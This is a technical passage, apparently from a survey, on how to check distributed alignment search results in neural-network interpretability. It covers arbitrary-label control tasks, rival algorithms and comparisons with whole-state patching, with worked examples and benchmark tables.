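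The search on the random network also has to run for long enough. Ming used 24,000 pairs, batches of 64 and five passes, which gives 1,875 training steps. In the untrained Pythia described earlier, the loss did not start to fall sharply until about step 6,000. That search used a different model and a non-linear map, so the comparison is rough, but a longer search on random BERT might have scored higher. Publishing the loss curves for both networks would let readers check whether the loss had stopped falling.

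Each score also needs its own baseline, which is the score without a swap. Random LLaMA-7B has a baseline of about 0, while Alpaca gets some pairs right because it already answers "yes" or "no". Subtracting one raw IIA from the other would combine this difference in baselines with the effect of the search.

### When only the trained network scores well

If DAS scores low on random networks and high on the trained network, the result depends on the trained weights. The trained network may still not use the subspace that DAS found, because training gives a network many features and the search can exploit one that serves another purpose or doesn't affect the output on ordinary inputs.

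The three-unit network from the first section, with the hidden state (x, 0, x), is an example. If we replace its output weights with random numbers w1, w2 and w3, the output on an ordinary input is (w1 + w3)x, which equals x only if w1 and w3 add up to 1. A swap doesn't change this output when base and source are the same number, so no direction scores perfectly on the random network. The control would therefore support the original result, even though the swap works through a unit that the trained network never uses.

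## Arbitrary labels and variables the network should not encode

A trained network has many features, and DAS may be able to use them to produce whatever output a researcher chooses. Two controls test this by keeping the trained network and changing the search target. The first replaces the correct answers with arbitrary ones to measure how easily the search can force an output. The second searches for a variable that the network should not encode or use, to test whether a high score is specific to the proposed variable.

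### Control tasks for probes

The use of arbitrary labels as a test comes from research on probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. A probe can do well on this task by recognising each word and remembering its usual tag. To measure how well probes can memorise in this way, Hewitt and Liang gave every word form one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "table" might always be tagged as an adverb. These labels don't depend on grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word and can only guess for words that were not in its training data.

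They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score about the same on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

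Selectivity also depends on the state that the probe reads. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) (the paper) 

reports that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the same probes read a randomly initialised model. If only the probe's own capacity mattered, the accuracy would stay the same. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers points the same way. A linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the random labels themselves, since they can produce a fairly trivial task that does not resemble natural language.

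*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the state encodes the property. This inference is safer when comparing two probes on the same state than when comparing two layers or models.

### "He" and "she" become "dog" and "give"

Wu and colleagues used the words "dog" and "give" as arbitrary answers for DAS, but only on a LLaMA model with random weights. Arora and colleagues used the same idea as a control for trained networks. In their gender agreement task, they replace the label "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give". They run each method on the new labels and subtract the resulting log odds ratio from the real task's ratio, separately for each layer and region of the sentence. To calculate overall selectivity, they take the best region in each layer and average over the layers.

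The results for Pythia-6.9b, the largest model they benchmark, are:

| Method | Log odds ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Principal component analysis | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS loses three quarters of its score and ends up below both the probe and the difference in means. It is more selective than the probe only in the three smallest models, and in the third by just 0.01. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from having access to the model's outputs during training.

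The probe's selectivity is higher than its raw score because its control score can be negative. Suppose a swap raises the log odds of "she" over "he" by 3.0 and lowers those of "give" over "dog" by 0.4. The selectivity is then 3.0 − (−0.4) = 3.4. Choosing the region with the highest selectivity widens the gap, because it favours regions where the control score is negative by chance.

For every method except DAS, the sign of the control score depends on which word is arbitrarily assigned to which class. These methods find their direction from the states, with or without using the two classes, and renaming the classes does not change it. The control therefore measures how the same swap affects two unrelated words. Assigning "dog" to the "she" sentences and "give" to the "he" sentences would reverse the sign of the score without changing its size, so the control score at each site would average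 to zero over both assignments. DAS trains a new direction for each assignment and can reach a positive score on both.

A linear approximation from Tanyel and Ayvaz helps to explain the large drop for DAS. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w describe how strongly the log odds respond to each dimension of the state. Swapping along a direction d of length 1 has the effect (w·d)(d·Δ), and the largest possible effect is

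½ (w·Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

For example, suppose Δ has length 10. For "she" against "he", w has length 1 and w·Δ is 2. For "give" against "dog", w also has length 1 but is perpendicular to Δ, so w·Δ is 0.

| Direction | "She" over "he" | "Give" over "dog" | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible for each pair of words | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Along Δ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The optimised direction has three times the effect of the other direction but half the selectivity. Its low selectivity means that the search could have obtained most of its score with any two words. The state may still encode the variable, since both directions transfer part of a real difference between the classes.

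Tanyel and Ayvaz found an error in the published comparison. The released CausalGym code passes the base and source token positions in the wrong order, which matters in 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, the probes and the difference in means scored much higher on those tasks, though DAS still had the largest effect. The same error presumably affects the selectivity figures in the table.

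### What the control leaves untested

Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, the one in CausalGym does not require memorising individual words, because all the "he" sentences still share one label and all the "she" sentences share the other. The search can use the difference the network already represents between the two groups and connect it to two new words. A high control score therefore shows that DAS can force an arbitrary output, but gives little evidence about whether it can memorise arbitrary labels.

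Arora and colleagues note that they could not copy the original design exactly, because the labels in their real tasks already depend on particular words. A test of memorisation would have to break up the classes, for example by assigning "dog" or "give" to each noun at random.

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* includes two such tests on the fine-tuned BERT model. In one, Ming shuffled the counterfactual labels among the base-source pairs. In the other, Ming assigned each example two random yes-or-no values in place of negation and the word relation, and built the training pairs from these values.

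| Target of the search | IIA | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negation and word relation | 0.952 | 77.4 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.507 | 679.7 |
| Random values | 0.503 | 2,372.5 |

The losses are more informative than the accuracies, because Ming does not say whether the accuracies come from training or test pairs, and no method can predict shuffled labels on new pairs, however much it has memorised. The high training losses show that the search did not fit the arbitrary labels even on its training pairs. This partly answers the earlier worry that the rotation for MoNLI had far more free parameters than training pairs. Under these settings, the extra parameters were not enough to memorise the labels, although a longer search might have fitted more of them.

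Both tests are easy to pass because neither target could explain how BERT solves the task. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so BERT still gives the correct answer, but a label computed from random values would be wrong about half the time. Ming acknowledges testing only obviously wrong causal models and suggests trying more plausible ones in future work.

### Rival variables in the original experiments

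Geiger and colleagues had already tested more plausible alternative algorithms, which solve the same task but store a different variable. In the rank sweeps, the identity of the first object stayed near the floor in hierarchical equality, but the identity of a word in MoNLI scored almost as high as the word relation.

The decomposition test described earlier then found a word's identity inside the subspace for the word relation, but did not find the first object inside the subspace for the left equality.

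These results changed Geiger and colleagues' interpretation of BERT. The first search suggested that layer 9 stores whether one word entails the other. After the second search, they describe the subspace as a "data structure" that holds the two words, so the network would have to compute the relation later. For hierarchical equality, they conclude that the network stores the relation without the objects.

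The design of the MoNLI pairs allows another explanation. The replacement word is always more general or more specific than the base's premise word, and both words go into a sentence template to make a sentence pair. If this pair is the source, as the description suggests, the source already contains the relation that the swap is supposed to produce.

Suppose the base has "taxi" in the premise and "car" in the hypothesis, and the new word is "minicab". Copying that word into the base gives "taxi" and "minicab", and "taxi" does not entail "minicab". But the source also consists of "taxi" and "minicab", so copying only the relation gives the same label. A subspace that contains only the relation could therefore pass the test for word identity. The decomposition test uses the same kind of training data, so it has the same weakness.

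Pairs for which the two variables predict different labels would settle the question. If the source has "machine" in the premise and "vehicle" in the hypothesis, copying the relation makes the base's label "neutral", because a machine need not be a vehicle. Copying the word "vehicle" gives the base the words "taxi" and "vehicle", which is an entailment. The equality experiment includes pairs of this kind, such as the earlier example with base (A, A, B, B) and source (C, C, B, B), so the low score for the first object is more informative than the high score for the word.

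### Rival algorithms in language models

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms for Alpaca's price task, all of which give the correct answer. The floor in the table is the approximate score with a random rotation. The last column shows the share of the gap between this floor and Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 that the best IIA covers.

| Stored variable | Best IIA | Floor | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
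| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 114% |
| That check and the one for the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 | 103% |
| The midpoint of the price range | 0.70 | 0.60 | 40% |
| The price range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 | 48% |

The first two clearly fit better, but the others also recover much of the distance. One reason may be that different variables often predict the same label. Suppose the base question is whether 5.00 lies between 2.00 and 6.00, and the source question is whether 4.00 lies between 5.50 and 9.50. Copying the source's midpoint, 7.50, moves the base's range to 5.50–9.50, so the answer becomes "no". Copying the result of the lower-limit check, which is false in the source, also gives "no". If the source's amount were 7.00 instead, the check would be true and the two predictions would differ.

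The choice of sites also favours the first two models. Wu and colleagues searched from the first digit of the amount onwards, and also searched the token just before it as a control. Alpaca cannot compute the limit checks before it has read the amount, but it can compute the price range and its midpoint earlier, from the instruction. The low scores are therefore evidence against the range and midpoint variables only at the searched sites. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed search does not prove that a structure is missing.

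In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, GPT-2 small has to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". It could work from the inside outwards or first rewrite the expression as "X or not Y", and the two algorithms are equally natural. Each has several variables, and the researchers search for each variable separately.

If every swap among the covered inputs must succeed, a single variable at layer 10 typically covers at most half of the 64 possible inputs. Some combinations that assign different inputs to different variables cover 75% or 88%. But if an IIA of 0.80 is enough, every candidate covers all the inputs. A researcher who had tested only one variable could have taken this score as support for it, although the other candidates also reach it.

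Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed can reveal such partial fits. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) does this after a rank-1 DAS search. It links two inputs if swapping the variable between them gives the predicted output in both directions, then looks for groups in which nearly all inputs are linked to each other. The algorithm explains the inputs outside these groups poorly, and a rival algorithm may fit them better.

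### Several algorithms that fit perfectly

More than one algorithm can also reach an IIA of 100% on the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

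Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas within the depth they allowed. They tested two of them on this network, trying every subset of units as the location for each intermediate variable. They found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each formula. In other networks with two to five units per hidden layer, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the layers grew. These counts include different locations for the same algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

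Sutter and colleagues' theorem relies on very flexible alignment maps. Méloux and colleagues instead assigned whole units to variables and trained no rotation, and they found that several algorithms remained possible even when IIA was perfect. An overly powerful search therefore cannot explain their result.

The networks are tiny, and XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from the added noise, so a mapping has few cases to satisfy. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Larger tasks may narrow the choice further, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale must show that it does.

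They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. An algorithm that predicts the effects of interventions may be useful even if another predicts them equally well. Wu and colleagues similarly hold that a perfect IIA identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. The lack of uniqueness matters more when someone claims that the network uses one algorithm instead of another.

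The hardest test of such a claim is a wrong but plausible model, one that solves the task and shares many predictions with the favoured model. Random values almost never fit, so their failure does not rule out any algorithm a researcher might seriously propose. If the plausible rival scores clearly lower than the favoured model under the same conditions, the experiment has ruled out a real alternative. If it scores equally high, researchers cannot use IIA to choose between the two.

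### Choosing a demanding control variable

A good control variable resembles the target in every respect except its role in the network.

| Property | Reason | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated with the target | An unrelated variable is too easy to reject | Count how often their values agree |
| Decodable from the state | The search cannot transfer information that is missing | Train a probe, with its own control task |
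| Not used by the network | If the network uses it, a high score is correct | Use a network built or trained to follow a known algorithm |
| Same number of values | More values may need a larger subspace | Compare the two lists of values |
| Same label balance | Different balances give different floors | Score both without a swap |

The third property is the hardest to establish, because DAS is supposed to find out whether a network uses a variable. This circularity does not arise when the network's algorithm is already known. In other networks, a high control score could mean that the search is too permissive, but it could also mean that the network uses the variable.

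Correlation between the target and control variables makes the test harder, but it also raises the score that the target's own subspace can achieve on the control. Suppose both variables are binary, they agree on 80% of inputs, and changing either one always reverses the answer. The two predicted labels then match if the variables agree on both the base and the source, or disagree on both. If the researcher draws base and source independently, this happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, so a subspace that transfers only the target gets 68% of the control labels right. Researchers should therefore also report IIA on the pairs where the predicted labels differ. On these pairs, the target's subspace would score 0% for the control, and a true subspace for the control variable would score 100%. If no such pairs exist, as may be the case for word identity in MoNLI, the control cannot separate the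 two variables.

In hierarchical equality, equality between the first and third objects would be a closer control than the identity of the first object. Like the left equality, it is either true or false and can be computed from the input, but the task never requires this comparison. The researcher could choose how often it agrees with the left equality when generating the inputs, but would still need a probe to confirm that the hidden state retains it.

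*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses Boundless DAS with closely matched pairs to look for the carry that enters a column in four-digit arithmetic. The base and source differ in this carry but have the same preceding output digit. For example, the additions 2 + 3 and 7 + 8 both put a 5 in the units column, but only the second carries a 1. The carry out of the target column also stays the same, so the counterfactual answer differs from the original in just one digit.

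The experiment covers two versions of a model from different stages of training. On held-out problems, the swap produced the exact counterfactual answer in 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other, even though the swapped subspaces were large, so DAS does not succeed with every plausible variable. The low scores do not show whether the models lack the carry, because it was the variable of interest and not a control known to be unused. The search may have failed, since the scores were also only 3.1% and 9.4% on the problems used to select the intervention. Searching for a variable that the models certainly use, such as an input digit, would help to tell whether the models lack the carry or the search failed to find it.

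## Comparing a learned subspace with a swap of the whole state

Control tasks and untrained networks test a whole experiment at once, but they do not show how much of a DAS effect at one layer and token comes from the network itself. In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz proposed whole-state patching as a reference for this. It copies the entire state at the same site from the source run and measures how far the output moves. Several benchmarks already include it as a baseline, called "vanilla" in CausalGym, "Full Rep." in RAVEL and "Full Vector" in MIB. Tanyel and Ayvaz judge all the other methods against it because it involves no training that could inflate its effect.

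### What a full copy transfers

Copying the full last state before the output from the source run gives exactly the source run's output, because only a normalisation step and the output weights follow that state. The copy's effect on the log odds therefore equals T, the full effect of the input. The same is true of copying every token position of one layer, if the two sentences have the same length and line up.

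At a single token in a middle layer, a full copy usually transfers only part of T, because the other tokens keep their base states. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with movie reviews in which the adjective and the verb both change from positive to negative. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the state at either word in layer 2 moves the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer. G, the effect of whole-state patching at such a site, therefore has to be measured. If a learned subspace at the site has a larger effect than G, the difference is its excess.

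### Why a part can exceed the whole

An excess could arise because DAS has separated the variable from other information that interferes with it, or because of the geometry of the swap.

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state and w the gradient of the log odds, as in the earlier linear approximation for selectivity. To first order, a swap along a unit direction d changes the log odds by (w·d)(d·Δ), and swapping the whole state changes them by w·Δ.

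Now choose perpendicular directions d₁ to dₙ that together cover all n dimensions of the state. Δ is the sum of its components along them, which gives

w·Δ = (w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + … + (w·dₙ)(dₙ·Δ)

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is negative, meaning that they move the output back towards the base answer.

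Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. The state changes by Δ = (1, 0), entirely along the variable, and the gradient is w = (1, 1). The best single direction lies halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5° to each.

| Swap | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along the variable | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction perpendicular to the best one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

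The best direction has a larger effect than the variable's own direction because it also moves the second dimension, which the input does not change. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it moves the second dimension back by the same amount. In this example there is no opposing mechanism for DAS to remove, and the direction with the larger effect describes the variable less accurately.

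If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the largest effect of one direction relative to a full copy is

largest effect / whole effect = (1 + 1/cos θ) / 2

| θ | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 45° | 1.21 |
| 60° | 1.5 |
| 79.7° | 3.3 |
| 85° | 6.2 |

When w and Δ are at 90°, copying the full state has no effect, but copying only the component along a direction halfway between them has an effect, as in the earlier two-dimensional example for random networks.

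The same formula applies to the average over many pairs if the output depends on the same direction of the state in each pair. This is almost exactly true at the last state for tasks with two possible answers. In 798 such cases (each one task in one model), the median angle was 79.7°, and half of the angles were between 73.1° and 83.2°. The formula gives ratios of about 2.2 to 4.7 for that range. At the median angle, only about 3% of the squared length of Δ lies along the direction that affects the answer, so most of the change is in other directions, which DAS can also use.

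Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle on the training pairs before training any direction. They used it to predict the largest effect on the test pairs, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model. The theory also predicts that swapping along w alone gives exactly the full effect, and the measured median was 1.000 T. They checked all the first-order statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

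### How the objective picks the direction

The network and the input pairs limit the effects that one direction can have, and the training objective determines where within those limits the search ends up. Cross-entropy keeps falling until the source answer has a probability of 1. Copying the whole state normally leaves that probability below 1, so the search can lower the loss further by making the source answer more probable than it is in the source run.

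To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one direction at the last state with different objectives, using the same pairs and the same three random starting points. Each range in the table covers the medians of the 14 models.

| Objective | What minimises it | Resulting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Certainty about the source answer | 1.64–3.00 T |
| Squared error | An effect equal to T on each pair | Median distance of 3.0% from T |
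| CDAS divergence | The source run's probabilities for all next tokens | 0.91–1.06 T |

CDAS is a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues published in 2026. With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the full effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Training for ten passes through the data instead of one gave much the same result, so the search had not stopped too early. DAS usually came close to the largest possible effect, with medians of 76% to 97% of that maximum.

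The grammatical tasks whose base answer is always the improbable word "ever" give more specific evidence for the role of the objective. Making "ever" even less likely raises the log odds but hardly changes the cross-entropy. As expected, DAS relied on this much less than the direction with the largest log-odds effect did, and in 27 cases DAS did not exceed T even though another direction could. When Tanyel and Ayvaz added each pair's mirror image, so that "ever" was the source answer half the time, the difference between the two directions disappeared.

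Training towards T with the squared error makes the size of the effect plausible, but it does not show that the direction represents the variable. Many directions can have an effect of exactly T, including w itself, which only reflects how the output weights act on the last state. A direction trained this way can also have the right average effect but the wrong effect on individual pairs. At the last state, its accuracy was 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for a full copy.

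The excess also complicates comparisons between models. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the effect of DAS relative to T grew by a median of 16% to 29% per task. The largest possible effect also grew, by 24% to 41%, which left more room for an excess. Higher DAS scores alone therefore don't show that larger models represent the variables more clearly. The growth was uneven, with almost none on RAVEL's factual tasks in Qwen2.5 and Llama.

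### Sites inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS at every second layer and in every part of the sentence, in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. They compared it with whole-state patching at the 18,221 sites that the difference between the two inputs can reach.

DAS had a significantly larger effect than the full copy at 16,489 of these sites (90%), by a median of 0.14 T. This was the case at 94% to 97% of sites on grammatical tasks and 53% to 81% on factual recall, name and sentiment tasks.

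Copying the full state at one token could understate what the network does there, since some information may only take effect together with another token's state. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also used a stronger reference, G*. It is the larger of the site's effect when copied alone and the effect it adds when another part of the sentence in the same layer is copied too. DAS still exceeded G* at 15,998 sites. Between 51% and 64% of its summed effect was in excess of G*, depending on the model and the way of summing.

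At 4,300 sites, DAS moved the output towards the source answer while the full copy had no significant positive effect even in its best context. At 1,147 of these sites, the full copy had a significant negative effect. The median DAS effect across the 4,300 sites was only 0.04 T, but one in ten effects was above 0.43 T. Noise in the reference is unlikely to explain the mismatch between DAS and the full copy, because the upper end of the interval for G* was below 0.013 T at nine in ten of these sites. The DAS effects resemble the dormant pathways described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) and the hidden pathways examined in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025).

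Much of the excess comes from changes in attention, the mechanism by which one token collects information from others. How much weight a token receives depends partly on its state, so a swap can make later tokens attend to a site that would otherwise receive little weight. To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run. This removed 58% of the summed excess over G, but the full copy kept 90% of its summed effect.

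The geometry for attention scores is similar to that for the output. An attention weight of 1% rises to about 50% only if the underlying score increases by 4.6. If the state changes in a direction that the score does not depend on, copying the whole state leaves the score unchanged to first order, but copying only the component along a direction halfway between that change and the score's gradient can still raise it. This explains how a large attention effect can arise, but the resulting formula did not predict where attention mattered any better than simple measures such as the size of the state change.

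The objective also matters inside the network. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used a squared error aimed at T, the effect exceeded that of the full copy by a median of 0.09 T, almost as much as the 0.11 T for cross-entropy. A single site normally passes on less than T, so aiming at T pushes the effect above that of the full copy. When they aimed the squared error at G instead, the effect ended up near G.

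They also found an effect larger than that of a full copy without training a direction. Outside the IOI task, the difference between the class averages had 0.88 times the summed effect of a full copy, the average gradient had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times. Memorisation by a search cannot produce this result, since all three directions come from simple averages.

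The first-order theory is less accurate here than at the last state. Its predicted excess had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the measured excess, and at 4,894 sites at least one training run exceeded the predicted maximum. The counts of sites do not depend on the theory, because both effects in each comparison were measured.

### The CausalGym ranking

CausalGym is the best-known case in which DAS has a larger effect than other methods. Arora and colleagues also list scores for copying the whole state in their appendix, so readers can check this lead without new experiments. The table shows some of their log odds ratios for the smallest Pythia model.

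| Task | Model accuracy | DAS | Linear probe | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 29 | 0.62 | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| Subject–verb agreement across "that the customers hated" | 0.79 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 2.13 |
| "Any" or "some" after "No consultant that has helped …" | 0.56 | 5.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| "Ever" or "never" after a similar opening | 0.38 | 5.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On the agreement task, all three interventions have about the same effect. On the "ever" task, the model does worse than chance and copying the whole state changes almost nothing, yet DAS has one of its larger effects. This effect counts fully in DAS's favor when methods are ranked by average score.

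Across the nine model sizes, the median ratio of the DAS score to the full-copy score ranged from 2.1 to 3.1. DAS scored higher than a full copy in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size, while the other methods did so in only 112 of 1,740. However, DAS was more selective than a full copy on the median task only in the two smallest models.

The error in the released code that swaps the base and source token positions affects this comparison too. It has no effect if the two sentences have the same number of tokens up to the end of the relevant region, as they do in ten of the tasks. In the other 19, the two sentences differ in length in between 12% and 100% of the training pairs. For those pairs, the code reads the state at the wrong word or at the padding added to the shorter sentence.

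Tanyel and Ayvaz ran the code with and without the error on five Pythia models. On the 19 tasks, correcting the error raised the effect of the difference-in-means method from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 times that of a full copy, and the probes reached 0.96–1.00. Both are close to 1, the value the theory predicts if each task changes the state along a single direction. DAS, retrained with the corrected code, still had 1.9 to 3.7 times the effect of the full copy. The error had therefore made the other methods look worse than they were, but it had not caused DAS to exceed the full copy.

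Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether DAS leads because it finds better places to intervene, which would justify the lead. They rebuilt the maps of effects in six models and compared DAS with G* in the region DAS ranked highest in each layer. DAS's excess over G* in these regions accounted for the whole gap between DAS and the full copy. The full copy did about as well there as in its own best regions.

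The rebuilt maps support one of the conclusions of Arora and colleagues, who traced how Pythia-1b passes on the information that a sentence begins with "No" instead of "The". The information moves first to the word "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb, and full copies show the same path. But between layers 6 and 8, DAS also has an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T at the opening word, where a full copy has an effect of at most 0.06 T. Someone looking only at the DAS map could conclude that the network still relies on that word in those layers.

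### A sentiment direction above 100%

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that represents whether a text is positive or negative. They used template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and measured how far a swap moves the output from one sentiment towards the other. On this scale, 100% is the difference between the outputs for the two original inputs. In Pythia-1.4b, the DAS direction scored 109.8%, logistic regression 71.1% and the difference in means 73.9%.

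Their training objective was the difference between the two answers' logits, which has no upper limit, so it always rewards a larger effect. However, their code trained the direction only at the adjective, then swapped it at every position of a layer for the published score. Training therefore did not directly optimize the intervention that produced 109.8%. A full copy of a layer scores exactly 100%, so the extra 9.8 points cannot come from information that a full copy would miss.

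Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment with the original code, using three starting points in each of seven models. Their 95% intervals account for the published score being the best across all layers.

| Model | Score (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 83.2 | 62.1–102.6 |
| Pythia-160m | 109.9 | 80.6–132.8 |
| Pythia-410m | 198.8 | 91.9–271.0 |
| Pythia-1b | 84.1 | 56.3–108.5 |
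| Pythia-1.4b | 114.7 | 85.0–137.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 124.9 | 81.8–160.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.0 | 69.5–87.3 |

With only 22 to 28 test prompts per model, six of the seven intervals include 100%. The published score may have exceeded 100% by chance, so it is a much weaker example of the excess than the CausalGym results. Pythia-410m is the doubtful case because its interval includes 100% only with a correction for small samples. Without the correction, the interval would run from 104.8% to 262.3%, and Tanyel and Ayvaz chose the corrected type of interval after seeing the model's first result.

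### Why accuracy can hide the excess

A swap that barely succeeds and one that overshoots both count as one success in IIA. So on pairs where swapping the whole state already gives the right answer, IIA cannot show whether swapping only the learned subspace has a larger effect.

Tigges and colleagues reported both kinds of score. Their DAS direction moved the logit difference by 109.8% and flipped the predicted sentiment in 100.0% of cases, which looks ideal if one sees only the flips. A two-dimensional version had a slightly larger average effect, 110.4%, but flipped only 95.5% of cases, so a larger average effect does not guarantee that a swap works on more pairs.

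Accuracy can reveal an excess when a full copy gets some pairs wrong. At the last state, a full copy is as accurate as the network is on the source inputs, so if DAS scores higher, its swap corrects some of the network's own mistakes. DAS exceeded the full effect in 1,103 cases, and its accuracy was significantly higher than the copy's in 555 of them. Inside the network, its accuracy was significantly higher at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess. Accuracy alone would have missed the excess in roughly half of the comparisons.

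RAVEL and most of MIB rank methods by accuracy. A new method that scores above DAS on them may locate variables better, or it may only, through training, shift more pairs past the threshold for counting as correct. Comparing the change in log odds it produces with the change from swapping the whole state would help to tell which.

### The three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned effect:

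1. Find G* for the site of the learned swap, together with a confidence interval. At the last state, G* is T.
2. Divide the learned effect by G*. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If G* is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

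In each case, they also repeat the learned swap with attention held at its base values. The table gives results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a movie review and a sentence about hearing a doctor say "vaccination". Effects are in units of T.

| Site | DAS | G* | Ratio | Share of the DAS effect lost without attention changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
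| Adjective, layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| Verb, layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | At most 0.0004 | – | 88% |
| Last word of the doctor sentence, layer 12 | 0.49 | At most 0.042 | – | 12% |

The verb in layer 10 seems more important than the adjective in layer 8 under DAS, but less important under the full copy. The ratio of 0.62 in the first row is not evidence against DAS, because G* may include an effect that the site has only in combination with another word.

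The check takes little compute compared with training. For each test pair at one site, it needs at most five runs with a swap and no gradients. Choosing the best context in a sentence with eight regions takes 15 swaps for each training pair, so a CausalGym task with 400 training and 100 test examples would need about 6,000 runs for this choice and 500 for the check. Researchers mapping the whole network can reuse many of these runs across sites, and those who only want the simpler reference G need one extra run per test pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz have released a library, OwnEffect, that calculates these quantities for directions from any method.

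### Where the reference can mislead

A full copy at one site creates a mixture of two runs, and the network may respond to that mixture more strongly than to either input. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at the adjective and verb of the movie reviews gave about 120% of the full effect in layer 14 and 122% in layer 15. The lower ends of the intervals were at least 104%, so this is unlikely to be chance. Pythia-410m was the only one of the seven models in the sentiment experiment where this happened. A learned effect of 110% at these positions would be above T but below G, so it should be compared with G. However, G measures how the network responds to a copied state when no subspace is learned, which is not necessarily how much that state contributes when all the others belong to the same input.

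The check also measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction is the right one. In the three-unit network from the first section, the misleading swap has the same effect as copying the whole state, so its ratio is 1 and it passes. Makelov and colleagues found a direction for name order in IOI and supported it with further evidence about the mechanism. Swapping along that direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for swapping the whole state, so its ratio is above 1. Such a ratio is therefore a reason to discount the additional effect, but not to reject the direction.

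No published reply to Tanyel and Ayvaz is known as of early December 2026. The most likely objection is that a full copy shows only a net effect. If a site held both the variable and a second feature that pushed the output the other way, the full copy could have little effect even though the network used both. DAS might then outperform the full copy because it had isolated the variable.

In the original pairs for six of CausalGym's agreement tasks, the noun can change together with its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". The change of noun might push the output in the opposite direction and make the full effect too small, which could explain why DAS exceeded it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with new pairs that changed only the number, such as "senators" and "senator". DAS still exceeded the full effect in all 84 cases, with median effects of 1.20 to 2.14 T, compared with 1.17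 to 2.09 T on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had an average effect of zero.

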